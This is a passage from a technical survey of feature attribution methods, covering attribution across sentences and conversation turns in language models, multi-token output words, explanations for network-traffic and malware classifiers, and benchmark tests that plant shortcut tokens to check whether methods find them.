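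A simpler way to get agreement is to estimate the word scores with LIME and add them up. With at most 100 samples, this method placed the top word in the top sentence slightly more often than C2FA did. In one review, however, it scored words in the second sentence highest, while C2FA favoured words in the first, which had a high sentence score. This example shows how the condition shifts credit between words, but not which explanation is right.

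### Steps of an answer and turns of a conversation

For long outputs, unit size also determines whether an explanation can include intermediate steps. If each sentence of the answer is a unit, the explanation can show the prompt influencing the conclusion through an earlier sentence, whereas scores for the whole answer as one unit can only attribute it directly to the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz build a graph of influence between sentences. For each sentence the model wrote, they score the influence of every earlier sentence, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. To score a prompt sentence, they multiply the scores along each path from the conclusion to that sentence and add up the products. Suppose the conclusion gets 0.3 from prompt sentence 1 and 0.7 from an intermediate step that draws entirely on prompt sentence 2. Sentence 2 then scores 0.7, whereas a method that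 follows only direct influence would give sentence 1 all the credit within the prompt.

The tests of the graph used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. A relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the total was within 50 percent of an equal share. With sentence masking on Qwen 3 8B, the graph raised coverage from 23 to 43 percent. It raised coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method and did better in all 120 deletion tests, though in some by only 0.001. Because the graph sets negative scores to zero, it can't show which sentences counted against the answer.

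Conversations with software agents have an even larger natural unit, the turn, which is one message from the user, the model or a tool. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim back through turns. In its example, an airline agent promises a full refund from travel insurance. A single round of attribution points to the tool message just before the promise, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist repeats the attribution for each turn it finds and eventually reaches the message in which the user gave a health reason for cancelling.

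At each step, Tokengeist scores the sentences of all earlier turns and gives each turn the score of its strongest sentence. It keeps at most three turns and continues from those the model wrote. If a turn is a tool's output, Tokengeist follows a fixed rule to the message that called the tool. With the two best attention-based scorers, the method found 87 percent of the original sources on TauBench, a set of airline and shopping conversations, compared with 18 percent for a single round. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample of them.

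Tang and colleagues also compared sentences and words as scoring units, using Llama-3.1-8B on 20 conversations with 122 claims. Edge F1 measures how well the links between turns match the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Better unit | Difference in edge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | sentence | 0.16 on ConFETTI, 0.13 on TauBench |
| AT2, a learned weighting of attention | sentence on ConFETTI, mixed on TauBench | 0.11 on ConFETTI |
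| AttnTrace, attention over random subsets of the text | word | 0.07 on TauBench |

Attention often concentrates on punctuation and common words. Each turn takes the score of its strongest unit, so when the units are words, one such spike can determine a turn's score. When the units are sentences, Tang and colleagues' formula adds up the attention on each sentence's tokens, so a spike remains in the score but makes up a smaller part of it. They say that sentences average the spikes out, but the formula is a sum, so it also favours long sentences. Taking the maximum favours turns with many sentences.

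AttnTrace repeatedly scores random subsets of the text, so smaller units let it vary the contents of each subset more finely. With words as the units, it found 28 percentage points more of the original sources on TauBench, but it needed many more runs, which Tang and colleagues consider impractical for large-scale use. They used sentences in all their main experiments, which puts AttnTrace at a disadvantage there.

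Sentences can also be too small a unit. ContextCite, a masking method similar to LIME, used 64 masked versions of each conversation, but a typical ConFETTI conversation had 77 sentences before the claim, so the regression had more scores to estimate than outputs to fit. ConFETTI conversations average about 17 turns, so 64 versions would be enough to estimate one score per turn.

Turns are much less precise, however. With average attention on ConFETTI, Tokengeist reached an F1 of 81 percent for finding the right turns but 47 percent for finding the right passages within them. Edge F1 doesn't measure this loss of precision, so the comparison of sentences and words shows which unit better identifies the right turn, not which better locates the evidence within it.

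### Output words that span several tokens

Language models also generate text in tokens, so the word to be explained may consist of several tokens. If the output is a log probability, an input unit's score for the whole word is the sum of its scores for the word's tokens, because the word's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. This holds for leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients, as long as the output tokens before each token stay fixed.

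Changes in the log probabilities of an output word's tokens add up to the change for the whole word, but changes in plain probabilities generally don't, because the token probabilities are multiplied. Suppose removing an input word lowers the probability of an output word's first token from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves the second token's at 0.5. The output word's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20, a drop of 0.20, but the drops for its two tokens add up to 0.40. With natural logarithms, both calculations give a drop of 0.69.

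Averaging over the output tokens, as Tang and colleagues do for attention, doesn't change how the input units rank for a given output word. It only prevents output words with many tokens from having larger scores than words with few. The library of Poché and colleagues shows the scores for one output token that the user selects. If that token is the last piece of a word, the scores explain why the model produced that ending given the earlier pieces, which may have little to do with why it chose the word.

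Comparisons between two words raise another problem. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, explain why a speech translation model chose a feminine form over a masculine one, or the reverse. They mask parts of the recording and measure the change in

p(chosen word) / [p(chosen word) + p(alternative)]

In one recording, the model translated "student" as "studentessa". Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for the masculine "studente". The masculine form scores higher only because "studente" is also the first piece of "studentessa". Its 0.908 includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "ssa", which it does about 99 percent of the time.

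Conti and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the probability of a word, including the plain product of its token probabilities and the nth root of that product for a word of n tokens. The root keeps words with many tokens from automatically scoring lower. For "studentessa" it gives √0.899 = 0.948, which puts the word ahead of "studente", but only because "studentessa" has two tokens. The root doesn't remove the overlap between the words.

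The third calculation corrects for word boundaries:

p(word) = product of the token probabilities · p(a new word starts after it) / p(a new word starts at its first token)

Punctuation after the word also counts as a new start. This correction lowers the probability of "studente" from 0.908 to 0.004. If it hardly changes the probability of "studentessa", the ratio for "studentessa" rises from just under 0.5 to more than 0.99. Masking then measures what moves the model away from a clear choice instead of an apparent tie.

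The boundary correction made little difference on average. Conti and colleagues erased the highest-scoring parts of each recording and counted how often the translation switched gender. The plain product and the boundary correction didn't differ significantly for French, Spanish or Italian, and switching between them changed which of the two forms ranked higher for fewer than ten words. The nth root did significantly worse for French. These significance tests treat successive points on the same curve as separate observations, so the p-values are probably too small. The boundary correction is still the right choice when one word is the beginning of the other, because the plain product then includes the longer word's probability in the shorter word's.

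## Packets, flows and other inputs that cannot be fully traced back

Words and sentences have their own vector entries, but many network classifiers receive numbers calculated from all the packets in a flow, so no entry belongs to a single packet. An analyst who has to stop an attack still needs to know which packets, hosts or protocols set off the alarm.

### What traffic classifiers receive

*The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts classifiers of encrypted traffic by their input: statistics of a whole flow, measurements for each packet in order, or raw bytes. Some intrusion detectors also carry over information from earlier traffic, which makes their scores harder to trace back.

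| Input | Example | Can a score return to a packet? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | the first 128 bytes of each packet | yes, with an indicator |
| Packet sequence | length, direction and time gap for each packet | yes, except for values that depend on several packets |
| Flow statistics | mean length, number of packets | only by removing the packet and recalculating |
| Current input plus memory | statistics over several time windows | only by replaying the traffic without the packet |

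With raw bytes, the indicator has to account for truncation and padding, and the extraction rule determines which packets can get a score. *SoK*, a review of encrypted-traffic classifiers by Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), distinguishes models that take the start of a session as one stream from models that take the start of each packet. Suppose a stream has room for 150 bytes and the packets have 60, 40 and 80. The model then receives the first two packets whole and the first 50 bytes of the third, so a fourth packet would get no score. If the first packet were longer, every later byte would move to a different entry.

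A packet sequence has one row per packet, so the scores in each row can be combined into one score for that packet, as they can for a word. The time gap is an exception because it depends on both the current packet and the previous one. If three packets arrive at 0, 10 and 40 milliseconds, the third row contains a gap of 30. Removing the second packet would change that gap to 40, but overwriting the second row with zeros leaves it at 30. CUMUL, one of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, uses a running total of packet lengths. Subtracting neighbouring totals would recover the lengths, but CUMUL keeps only a sample of points from the curve of running totals.

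### The mean length of three packets

A flow classifier might receive the lengths 60, 40 and 80 as a single entry, their mean of 60. If this entry gets a high score, there are several ways to divide the mean among the packets:

| Way to divide the mean | 60-byte packet | 40-byte packet | 80-byte packet | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each packet's bytes divided by 3 | 20 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 60 |
| Mean with the packet minus mean without it | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
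| Shapley values, with 0 for an empty flow | 20 | 5 | 35 | 60 |

In the first row, a packet shrinks to zero bytes but still counts as a packet. Shrinking the 40-byte packet this way lowers the mean to 46.7. Removing it raises the mean to 70, because only two packets are left. The packet's share is therefore positive in the first row and negative in the second. Shapley values add up to the mean, but they depend on the value we choose for a flow without packets, whose mean is undefined.

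Settling on one of these rows wouldn't be enough, because removing the packet also changes other entries. Suppose a linear detector uses three statistics:

| Statistic | All packets | Without the 40-byte packet | Weight | Contribution of the packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, bytes | 60 | 70 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| Number of packets | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean time gap, milliseconds | 20 | 40 | −0.005 | 0.1 |
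| Detector's output | 1.1 | 0.9 | | 0.2 |

The packet raised the output by 0.2, but if we change only the mean length, from 60 to 70, the output rises to 1.2 and the packet appears to have lowered it by 0.1. The altered row is also impossible, since three packets with 180 bytes in total can't have a mean length of 70.

To score the packet correctly, one has to go back to the recording:

1. Extract the statistics from the full recording and run the model.
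2. Delete the packet from the recording.
3. Extract all the statistics again from what remains.
4. Run the model on the new row and subtract its output from the original one.

This is ordinary masking of whole units, where the function that turns the on/off vector into an input also extracts the features. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all work on it without changes. But the extraction program has to run for every masked version, so in a long flow it may be better to group the packets, for example by direction or by request.

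The user also has to decide whether removing a packet changes the timestamps of later packets. The table leaves the third packet at 40 milliseconds. If it is instead moved earlier by the 10 milliseconds between the first two packets, the mean gap is 30, the output is 0.95 and the removed packet scores 0.15. Deleting a packet that opens or closes a connection can cause a larger change, because the extraction program may then divide the traffic into different flows.

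None of this works without the recorded packets, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that many public datasets contain only the extracted statistics. Methods that don't need an inverse, such as Latent SHAP, don't help either, because they need a function from the model's input to the units, and no function can recover the packets from a mean. With such a dataset, a user can explain the verdict in terms of mean packet length but not in terms of individual packets.

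### LEMNA and the tie between neighbours

Other methods keep the entries the model receives and try to take account of the relations among them. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, objected that LIME treats features as independent and fits a straight line to a response that is often curved. Their method for security classifiers changes both:

1. Set random subsets of the input's features to zero and run the model on each version. Guo and colleagues used 500 versions.
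2. Fit a mixture of several linear regressions, six in their tests, which together can follow a curved response.
3. While fitting, limit how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ.
4. Choose the regression that fits best near the input and rank the features by its coefficients.

The limit in step 3 is called a fused lasso. For features with coefficients β₁ to β_M, it requires

|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |β_M − β_{M−1}| ≤ S

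A small S makes neighbours share nearly the same coefficient. In a product review, this can highlight the phrase "not worth the price" where LIME might select only "not".

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a recurrent network that finds where functions begin in program code and on a detector of malicious PDF files, neither of which reads network traffic. The mixture's predictions had a typical error of 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for LIME. This error measures the fit of all six regressions combined, but the explanation shows only one. The deletion tests are more direct evidence. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the five top-ranked bytes out of 200, the network still recognised at most a quarter of the function starts. Copying a PDF's five top features into a file of the opposite class changed that file's classification in 75 percent of cases. LIME did no better on the PDF detector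 than choosing features at random.

The explanations of function starts also made sense to experts. In one case, LEMNA highlighted the filler bytes that compilers often insert before a function. In another, it attributed an error to the same kind of filler appearing in the middle of a function.

Guo and colleagues set the limit S to 0.0001 for program code and to 10,000 for PDFs, whose 135 statistics they considered relatively independent. Taken literally, a limit of 0.0001 means that no two coefficients in a regression can differ by more than that, so the ranking depends entirely on tiny differences. Raising the limit tenfold hardly changed their results on code. A limit of 10,000 leaves the coefficients practically untied, so tying them together can't explain LEMNA's advantage on PDFs.

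### xNIDS and the traffic that came before

Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *xNIDS* that the assumption behind LEMNA's tie fails for network traffic. The entries for TCP and UDP, two protocols for carrying data, may be neighbours, but a packet uses one or the other. If a packet uses TCP, its UDP entry is already zero. Setting that entry to zero changes nothing, so the sample contains no information about UDP's coefficient. If UDP is the last entry in the row, a tight limit then gives it the same coefficient as TCP, and UDP ranks among the most important features even though the packet didn't use it.

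Their other objection is that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA vary only the current input, while an intrusion detector may have raised the alarm because of earlier inputs. Suppose a detector keeps a running total of bytes and halves it before adding each packet's size. After packets of 60, 40 and 80 bytes, the total is 115, of which 35 comes from the first two packets. Varying the last packet reveals nothing about those 35 bytes. Deleting the 40-byte packet and replaying the rest gives 110. The deleted packet had contributed 20 to the total, but the total falls by only 5 because the first packet is now halved once instead of twice and so contributes 30 instead of 15.

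xNIDS samples around past inputs as well:

1. Find how many recent inputs are needed to bring the detector's output within 0.01 of its original value, doubling or halving the number each time.
2. Try leaving out all the inputs from one host, then all those of one protocol, and drop any that make no difference.
3. Create altered versions of the remaining inputs, with more changes to recent ones.
4. Fit a linear function that uses few groups of features and few features within each group.

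Step 4 uses a sparse group lasso, which minimises

(1/2n) · Σ (prediction error)² + (1 − α)λ · Σ √p_q · ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ · Σ |βⱼ|

Here n is the number of altered versions, and β_q contains the coefficients of the p_q features in group q. The middle term can remove a whole group, and the last term can remove single features from a group that stays. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, so most of the penalty acts on groups. Features in the same group can have very different coefficients, which LEMNA's tie prevents. The groups should come from the detector's design. If they are unknown, xNIDS can form them from correlations in the data. Without data, it treats every feature as its own group.

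Wei and colleagues compared the methods on four detectors. For attacks, they set up to ten top-ranked features to zero. For harmless traffic this rarely changed the verdict, so they inserted the values from the most similar attack instead. The table shows the area under the curve of the detectors' remaining accuracy, so lower is better:

| Method | Kitsune | ODDS | RNN-IDS | AE-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
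| xNIDS | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| LEMNA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

xNIDS did best on all four. It was also more stable, with 81 to 91 percent of the top features recurring in every repeated run, compared with at most 64 percent for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA's poor results are less conclusive. Wei and colleagues ran it with the tight limit of 0.0001, whereas Guo and colleagues had loosened the limit for hand-made statistics. A looser limit might have brought LEMNA closer to LIME. The comparison also tests the sampling of past inputs and the grouped fit together, so it can't show how much each of them helps.

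Wei and colleagues report separate evidence that earlier inputs matter: in 26 to 36 percent of attack samples, the current input alone lacked the information for a useful explanation. For example, a scan for weak points in a network uses several protocols one after another, and the current packet contains only one of them. For such a scan, xNIDS highlighted three protocols that devices use to find each other on a local network.

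xNIDS then turns its explanations into firewall rules for a flow, a host or several hosts. With a middle setting between caution and aggressiveness, the rules blocked 96 percent of malicious traffic and let 99 percent of harmless traffic through. An analyst can therefore act on these explanations, although a rule that blocks a whole host can succeed even if the explanation picked out the wrong packets.

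A past input may also summarise many packets. Each input to Kitsune is a row of 115 statistics, 23 for each of five time windows, and every statistic is calculated from a series of packets. If xNIDS gives a row a high score, that score doesn't show which packets were responsible, which is the same problem as with a mean. To score a packet, the user has to delete it from the recording and replay the traffic from that point, so that Kitsune can recalculate every later row.

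### A learned mask over bytes

Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, explain classifiers that read raw bytes. LIME draws its masks at random, but their method, Traffic-Explainer, learns one. It multiplies the embedding of each byte by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers to minimise

α₁ · max(0, sum of the mask − B) + α₂ · (−log probability of the predicted class)

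The second term favours masks that preserve the prediction. Keeping every byte would satisfy this term, so the first term penalises masks whose sum exceeds a budget B. Because the method learns the whole mask at once, it can select bytes that matter only in combination. Each explanation took about two seconds.

The tests used four datasets of application traffic. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of predictions that stayed the same when only the top 5 percent of bytes remained. The second is the percentage that changed when those bytes were removed:

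| Dataset | Traffic-Explainer | LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCX-VPN | 97.5 / 82.8 | 94.9 / 69.4 | 69.4 / 50.3 | 35.7 / 4.5 |
| ISCX-nonVPN | 92.4 / 78.5 | 75.7 / 42.8 | 40.0 / 14.9 | 25.6 / 4.6 |
| ISCX-Tor | 92.0 / 86.8 | 68.4 / 68.4 | 32.8 / 28.7 | 14.4 / 3.5 |
| ISCX-nonTor | 96.1 / 71.1 | 69.0 / 21.0 | 31.8 / 12.5 | 42.4 / 1.8 |

The first number favours Traffic-Explainer, because its mask was trained to preserve the prediction with few bytes. The second number is a fairer test. The appendix of Ponraj and colleagues defines it the opposite way, as the percentage of predictions that stay the same, but under that definition random removal would have changed nearly every prediction. The table leaves out their SHAP results because they are identical for budgets of 1, 5 and 10 percent, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

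It is also unclear whether the mask applies to byte positions or byte values. The method's definition has one mask number for each position in the traffic, but the implementation details give the mask 257 numbers. A byte can take 256 values and one further value marks padding, so the mask apparently has one number for each value. Hiding the value 0 would then remove every zero byte from every packet. The top 5 percent would be about 13 values, which can make up much more than 5 percent of the traffic.

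In that case, the "0th/1st/9th bytes" that Ponraj and colleagues call crucial for chat traffic are the values 0, 1 and 9, wherever they occur. An analyst who read them as positions would look in the wrong place, and the scores couldn't be traced back to a packet. A mask over positions would avoid this problem.

In another experiment, Ponraj and colleagues swapped the top 10 percent of bytes between flows from different countries. This often changed the predicted country, even for classifiers that weren't used to produce the explanation. They conclude that these bytes characterise each country's traffic, but the classifiers could also have learned the same coincidental pattern in the dataset. The altered traffic may also be invalid. They say that the checksums stay correct because they exchanged blocks of 16 bits, but an IP header's checksum is calculated from the sum of its 16-bit blocks.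 Rearranging blocks within a header preserves this sum, while replacing them with different blocks from another packet generally changes it.

The units are clearer in their last application, which identifies the undersea cable a connection uses, because each input entry belongs to one stop along the route. The model receives the round-trip time to each stop, and in the examples shown the highest scores fell on the stops where this time jumped.

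### What highlighted bytes mean

Even when a byte's score is correct, readers can misunderstand why the byte matters. If a heat map highlights bytes from an encrypted message, a reader may assume that the classifier has found a pattern in the content. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested whether such a pattern exists by removing or randomising parts of the traffic in 348 experiments with ET-BERT and YaTC, two transformers that read raw bytes. Each dataset had ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

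With all the data, ET-BERT reached an average accuracy of 0.96 and YaTC 0.90. Randomising the addresses and ports lowered this to 0.51 and 0.62. The next tests kept the addresses and ports hidden and used only designs that can draw on any part of a session:

| Information left in the traffic | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Other header fields and payload | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Other header fields only | 0.63 | 0.57 |
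| Encrypted payload only | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Payload with every byte set to the same value | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Payload with every byte replaced at random | 0.12 | 0.30 |

ET-BERT learned almost nothing from the encrypted payload. YaTC did somewhat better than guessing, but it did just as well with random bytes, and better still when all the bytes were identical. It had learned the length of the payload, which remains visible when the content is gone. A highlighted byte near the end of a message may therefore mark where the message stops and the padding begins.

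Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained the classifiers for every test, so their results show what a model can learn from each part of the traffic, not what an existing model used for one prediction. A trained model could still react to payload bytes it had memorised. To check a single explanation, an analyst can replace the highlighted payload with random bytes of the same length and run the existing model again. If the output stays the same over several random replacements, the payload's content didn't affect the prediction.

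Highlighted header bytes can also be misleading. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a random number in each session, so the leading digits of these sequence numbers stay nearly constant within a session. If packets from one session appear in both the training and the test data, the model can identify the session and predict the label it learned for it. An explanation that highlights these bytes is faithful to the model, but the bytes contain no information about the application. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues randomised the sequence numbers and similar fields, including timestamps, the average accuracy of both models fell to 0.49.

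Some supposedly encrypted bytes are readable text. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no sign of the encryption protocols TLS, DTLS or QUIC in 98.9 percent of sessions in ISCXVPN2016 and 89.3 percent in ISCXTor2016. These appear to be the collections behind Ponraj and colleagues' four datasets. The check would miss other forms of encryption, and the share may differ in Ponraj and colleagues' data because they used processed flows. Even so, a highlighted payload byte in these datasets is not evidence that the classifier can extract information from encrypted data.

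The meaning of a position can also change when a protocol does. Browsers have begun to use a key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers, which increases the client's part of the key from 32 to 1,216 bytes. Later content in the opening messages moves accordingly. Li and colleagues recorded visits to the same 195 websites with the old and the new exchange. Classifiers trained on the old traffic lost much of their accuracy on the new:

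| Classifier | Old key exchange | New key exchange |
|---|---|---|
| CUMUL | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| ET-BERT | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| YaTC | 1.00 | 0.36 |

ET-BERT and YaTC did equally well on the new traffic when trained on it, so the websites were still recognisable. A heat map averaged over both kinds of traffic would combine bytes that share only their position. Labelling each byte with its protocol field before averaging would prevent this.

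### Building packet scores into the model

Instead of tracing scores back through an existing model, one can design a model whose parts already correspond to readable units. Jin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic-CBM*, condense each flow into 18 numbers, which they call concepts, and base the prediction on those numbers alone:

| Concepts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 6 | groups of flow statistics, such as packet lengths or times |
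| Temporal | 4 | the sequence of packet volumes, times, directions or TCP fields |
| Packet-level | 5 | the bytes of one of the first five packets |
| Cross-packet | 3 | the front, middle or back parts of those five packets |

The score of each class is a sum:

z = β₀ + Σ gᵢ(cᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Each function gᵢ depends on one concept, and each gᵢⱼ on a pair. The contribution of the second packet's byte concept is therefore a term that an analyst can read directly, without an indicator or masking. Unlike rewriting a trained model in new units, this approach requires training the model in this form from the start.

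The term still isn't the second packet's total contribution, because that packet also affects the mean length, the time gaps and all three cross-packet concepts, and the 18 concepts can form up to 153 pairs. Deleting the packet moves the third one into its place and changes nearly every concept. Packets after the fifth have no byte concept and can contribute only through the statistics and sequences. To measure a packet's full effect, the user again has to remove it and recalculate the input.

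The concepts are also less meaningful than their name suggests. Jin and colleagues did not label them by hand, and each is a learned summary of a fixed part of the data. When the second packet makes a large contribution, the evidence in it could be a feature of the application or a number that happens to identify the session, so the tests with randomised bytes are just as necessary here.

### Malware features lost by selection and hashing

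The same questions arise for malware, where feature extraction often discards most of a program. The FINER paper, by He and colleagues, argues that an attribution method examines only the model, so its explanations can't include anything about the program that the features don't encode. It also argues that the more abstract the features are, the less an analyst can learn from an explanation. Its examples are feature selection in Drebin, a detector of Android malware, and hashing in Ember, a dataset of features from Windows programs.

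Feature selection keeps only the features that experts or a program picked as useful. If an app contacts a suspicious web address that isn't among them, deleting the address leaves the model's input unchanged, so the address gets a score of zero. As with truncated tokens, a zero doesn't mean that the address is harmless. High scores can also mislead the analyst. If malicious apps usually make two calls together and the extraction keeps only the harmless one, the harmless call gets the high score.

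Hashing assigns a huge number of possible names to a fixed number of slots. Suppose the function names "CreateFile" and "InternetOpen" both fall into slot 7, which counts how many of its names occur. A program that contains each name once has a 2 there, and the model's input doesn't show which names produced it. An analyst who has the program can find out by hashing its names again. Deleting either name lowers the count to 1, so both get the same leave-one-out score. If the program contains only "CreateFile", that name gets the whole score of slot 7, although replacing it with "InternetOpen" would not change the model's output.

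Some versions of hashing add 1 for half of the names and subtract 1 for the others. If our two names have opposite signs, the slot contains 0, and gradient times input gives it a score of 0. Deleting one of the names changes the slot to 1 or −1 and may change the verdict. The vector entry's score misses this effect, but deleting the name and extracting the features again would reveal it.

The claim by He and colleagues is right about distinctions that the model never received, but it doesn't rule out tracing an effect to its source. For example, the mean packet length of a flow doesn't contain the length of the second packet, but that packet still has a measurable effect on the output. To measure this effect, an analyst needs the original recording or program and must be able to run the extraction again.

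Their rule about abstraction also has exceptions. Raw bytes are the least abstract input a traffic classifier can have, but ET-BERT and YaTC got no information from the encrypted bytes except how many there were. A statistic of payload lengths would have provided the same information in a form that people can read.

For malware, recalculation means deleting a function from the program, extracting the features again and comparing the verdicts. The function's score then reflects only its effect on those features. If a routine that encrypts a victim's files and one that encrypts a backup change the features in the same way, they get the same score, so the analyst has to read the code to tell them apart.

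## Which methods find the units a model relied on

Methods may disagree about which unit mattered, even when an analyst can trace every score to a unit. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a BERT classifier and a film review that contains the word "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradient gave this word the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacts to people's names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

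### Three tests

A deletion test, such as comprehensiveness, masks the top-ranked units, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked units, so a small fall is good. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs both tests on models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by setting token embeddings to zero and measuring the probability of the correct next token. These tests work on any trained model and don't require knowing the right answer in advance. But the fall also depends on what replaces the masked units, and a small fall in a deletion test doesn't prove the ranking wrong. In the earlier example of a toxic text with two insults, masking only the top-ranked one changes nothing.

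Researchers can test an attribution method against a known answer by planting a shortcut. They train a model on data in which a special token reveals the label, confirm that the model uses the token, and check whether the method ranks that token first. Because the model is built for the test, a good result may not hold for another model or a subtler cue.

Human labels are the words that people marked as reasons for a verdict. Comparing attribution scores with these labels measures agreement with people and does not show what the model relied on. If a classifier relies on a planted token but the explanation highlights "wonderful", people may well approve of the explanation even though it is wrong about the model.

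### Planted shortcuts in BERT and LSTM classifiers

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that was common before transformers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a rule, for example that the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens, set the labels by the rule and add these texts to the data, which makes it 20 percent larger.
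3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts in which only the rule predicts the label. The first model should be right nearly always and the second half the time.
5. Score the tokens and calculate precision, the share of the top k places that planted tokens occupy, where k is the number of planted tokens in the text.

Three rules determined the labels. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. In step 4, all the models trained on mixed data reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy, while those trained on the original data got 50 percent, so the models trained on mixed data clearly used the planted tokens.

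The table averages precision over the three rules. IMDB's film reviews are about ten times as long as SST2's, and Toxicity contains comments from Wikipedia.

| Method and pooling | BERT: SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity | LSTM: SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input, sum | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
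| Integrated gradients, sum | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

For integrated gradients, the table shows the baseline that worked best for each model, the mask token for BERT and zero for the LSTM.

On BERT, the length of the raw gradient and its L1 norm both found nearly every planted token. The mean of the same gradients found fewer than half, so the difference comes entirely from the pooling rule. On the LSTM, gradient times input did much better than the gradient's length. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

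The norm measures sensitivity, which suits this task because swapping "#0" for "#1" flips the label. Precision depends only on whether a token ranks high. A developer looking for shortcuts in a BERT classifier therefore has good reason to use the norm, though its success doesn't make it a measure of contribution.

A year earlier, Sushil and colleagues had also found that dot products worked best on LSTMs, using their synthetic medical notes. They knew which words determined each label and checked how many of them ranked at the top. For one network, the dot product of gradient and embedding recovered 50 percent of these words, the L2 score 38 percent and the sum of the raw gradients 34 percent. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a verified shortcut, because a network with 92 percent accuracy may not have used every word in the labelling rule.

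Testing a method only on simple shortcuts can make it look better than it is. On the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for the single-token rule on all three datasets, but only 0.35 on IMDB when the token counted only if a second token was also present. A precision near 0.5 on a two-token rule can mean that a method always finds one token but ranks the other far down. With the gradient norm on Toxicity, a reader had to go an average of 26 places down the LSTM's ranking to find both tokens, compared with 2 places for BERT.

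Settings that users rarely report also changed the results. For BERT on SST2, integrated gradients with a mask baseline found the single token in 71 percent of texts when explaining the logit (the raw class score) and in 48 percent when explaining the probability. LIME's precision for the single token on Toxicity was 0.67 with 100 samples and 0.98 with 1,000.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched gradient times input to two decimals on BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and rule, for both logits and probabilities. Bastings and colleagues conclude that extra steps along the path make no difference. Such an exact match is surprising for a non-linear network, and could also be due to a fault in the set-up. All the results come from a single training run per model.

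### Mean and L2 norm across languages

Zaman and Belinkov test attribution methods without planted tokens or masks. They give a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, match the words between the two, and calculate the rank correlation between the matched words' attribution scores. They reason that the model treats the two sentences alike, so a faithful method should highlight the same words in both. They used two transformers, multilingual BERT (2018) and XLM-R (2019), which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The translations were in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

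The table lists these correlations alongside results from a deletion test and a comparison with human labels. The last column comes from English BERT models on a related dataset. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the mean and the second is for the L2 norm.

| Method | Correlation across translations | Comprehensiveness | Precision against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 / 0.72 | 0.295 / 0.315 | 0.40 / 0.65 |
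| Integrated gradients | 0.19 / 0.61 | 0.304 / 0.310 | 0.47 / 0.63 |
| Saliency | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.308 / 0.316 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 / 0.70 | 0.278 / 0.311 | 0.23 / 0.44 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.23 | 0.291 | 0.52 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.297 | 0.41 |

The L2 norm did better than the mean almost everywhere, but correlation across translations is a questionable test of faithfulness, because consistency may be necessary for a faithful method but isn't sufficient. Layer activation came second, even though it measures only how strongly a layer responds to each word, regardless of the output. A method could also do well by always highlighting rare words, since a rare word usually has a rare translation.

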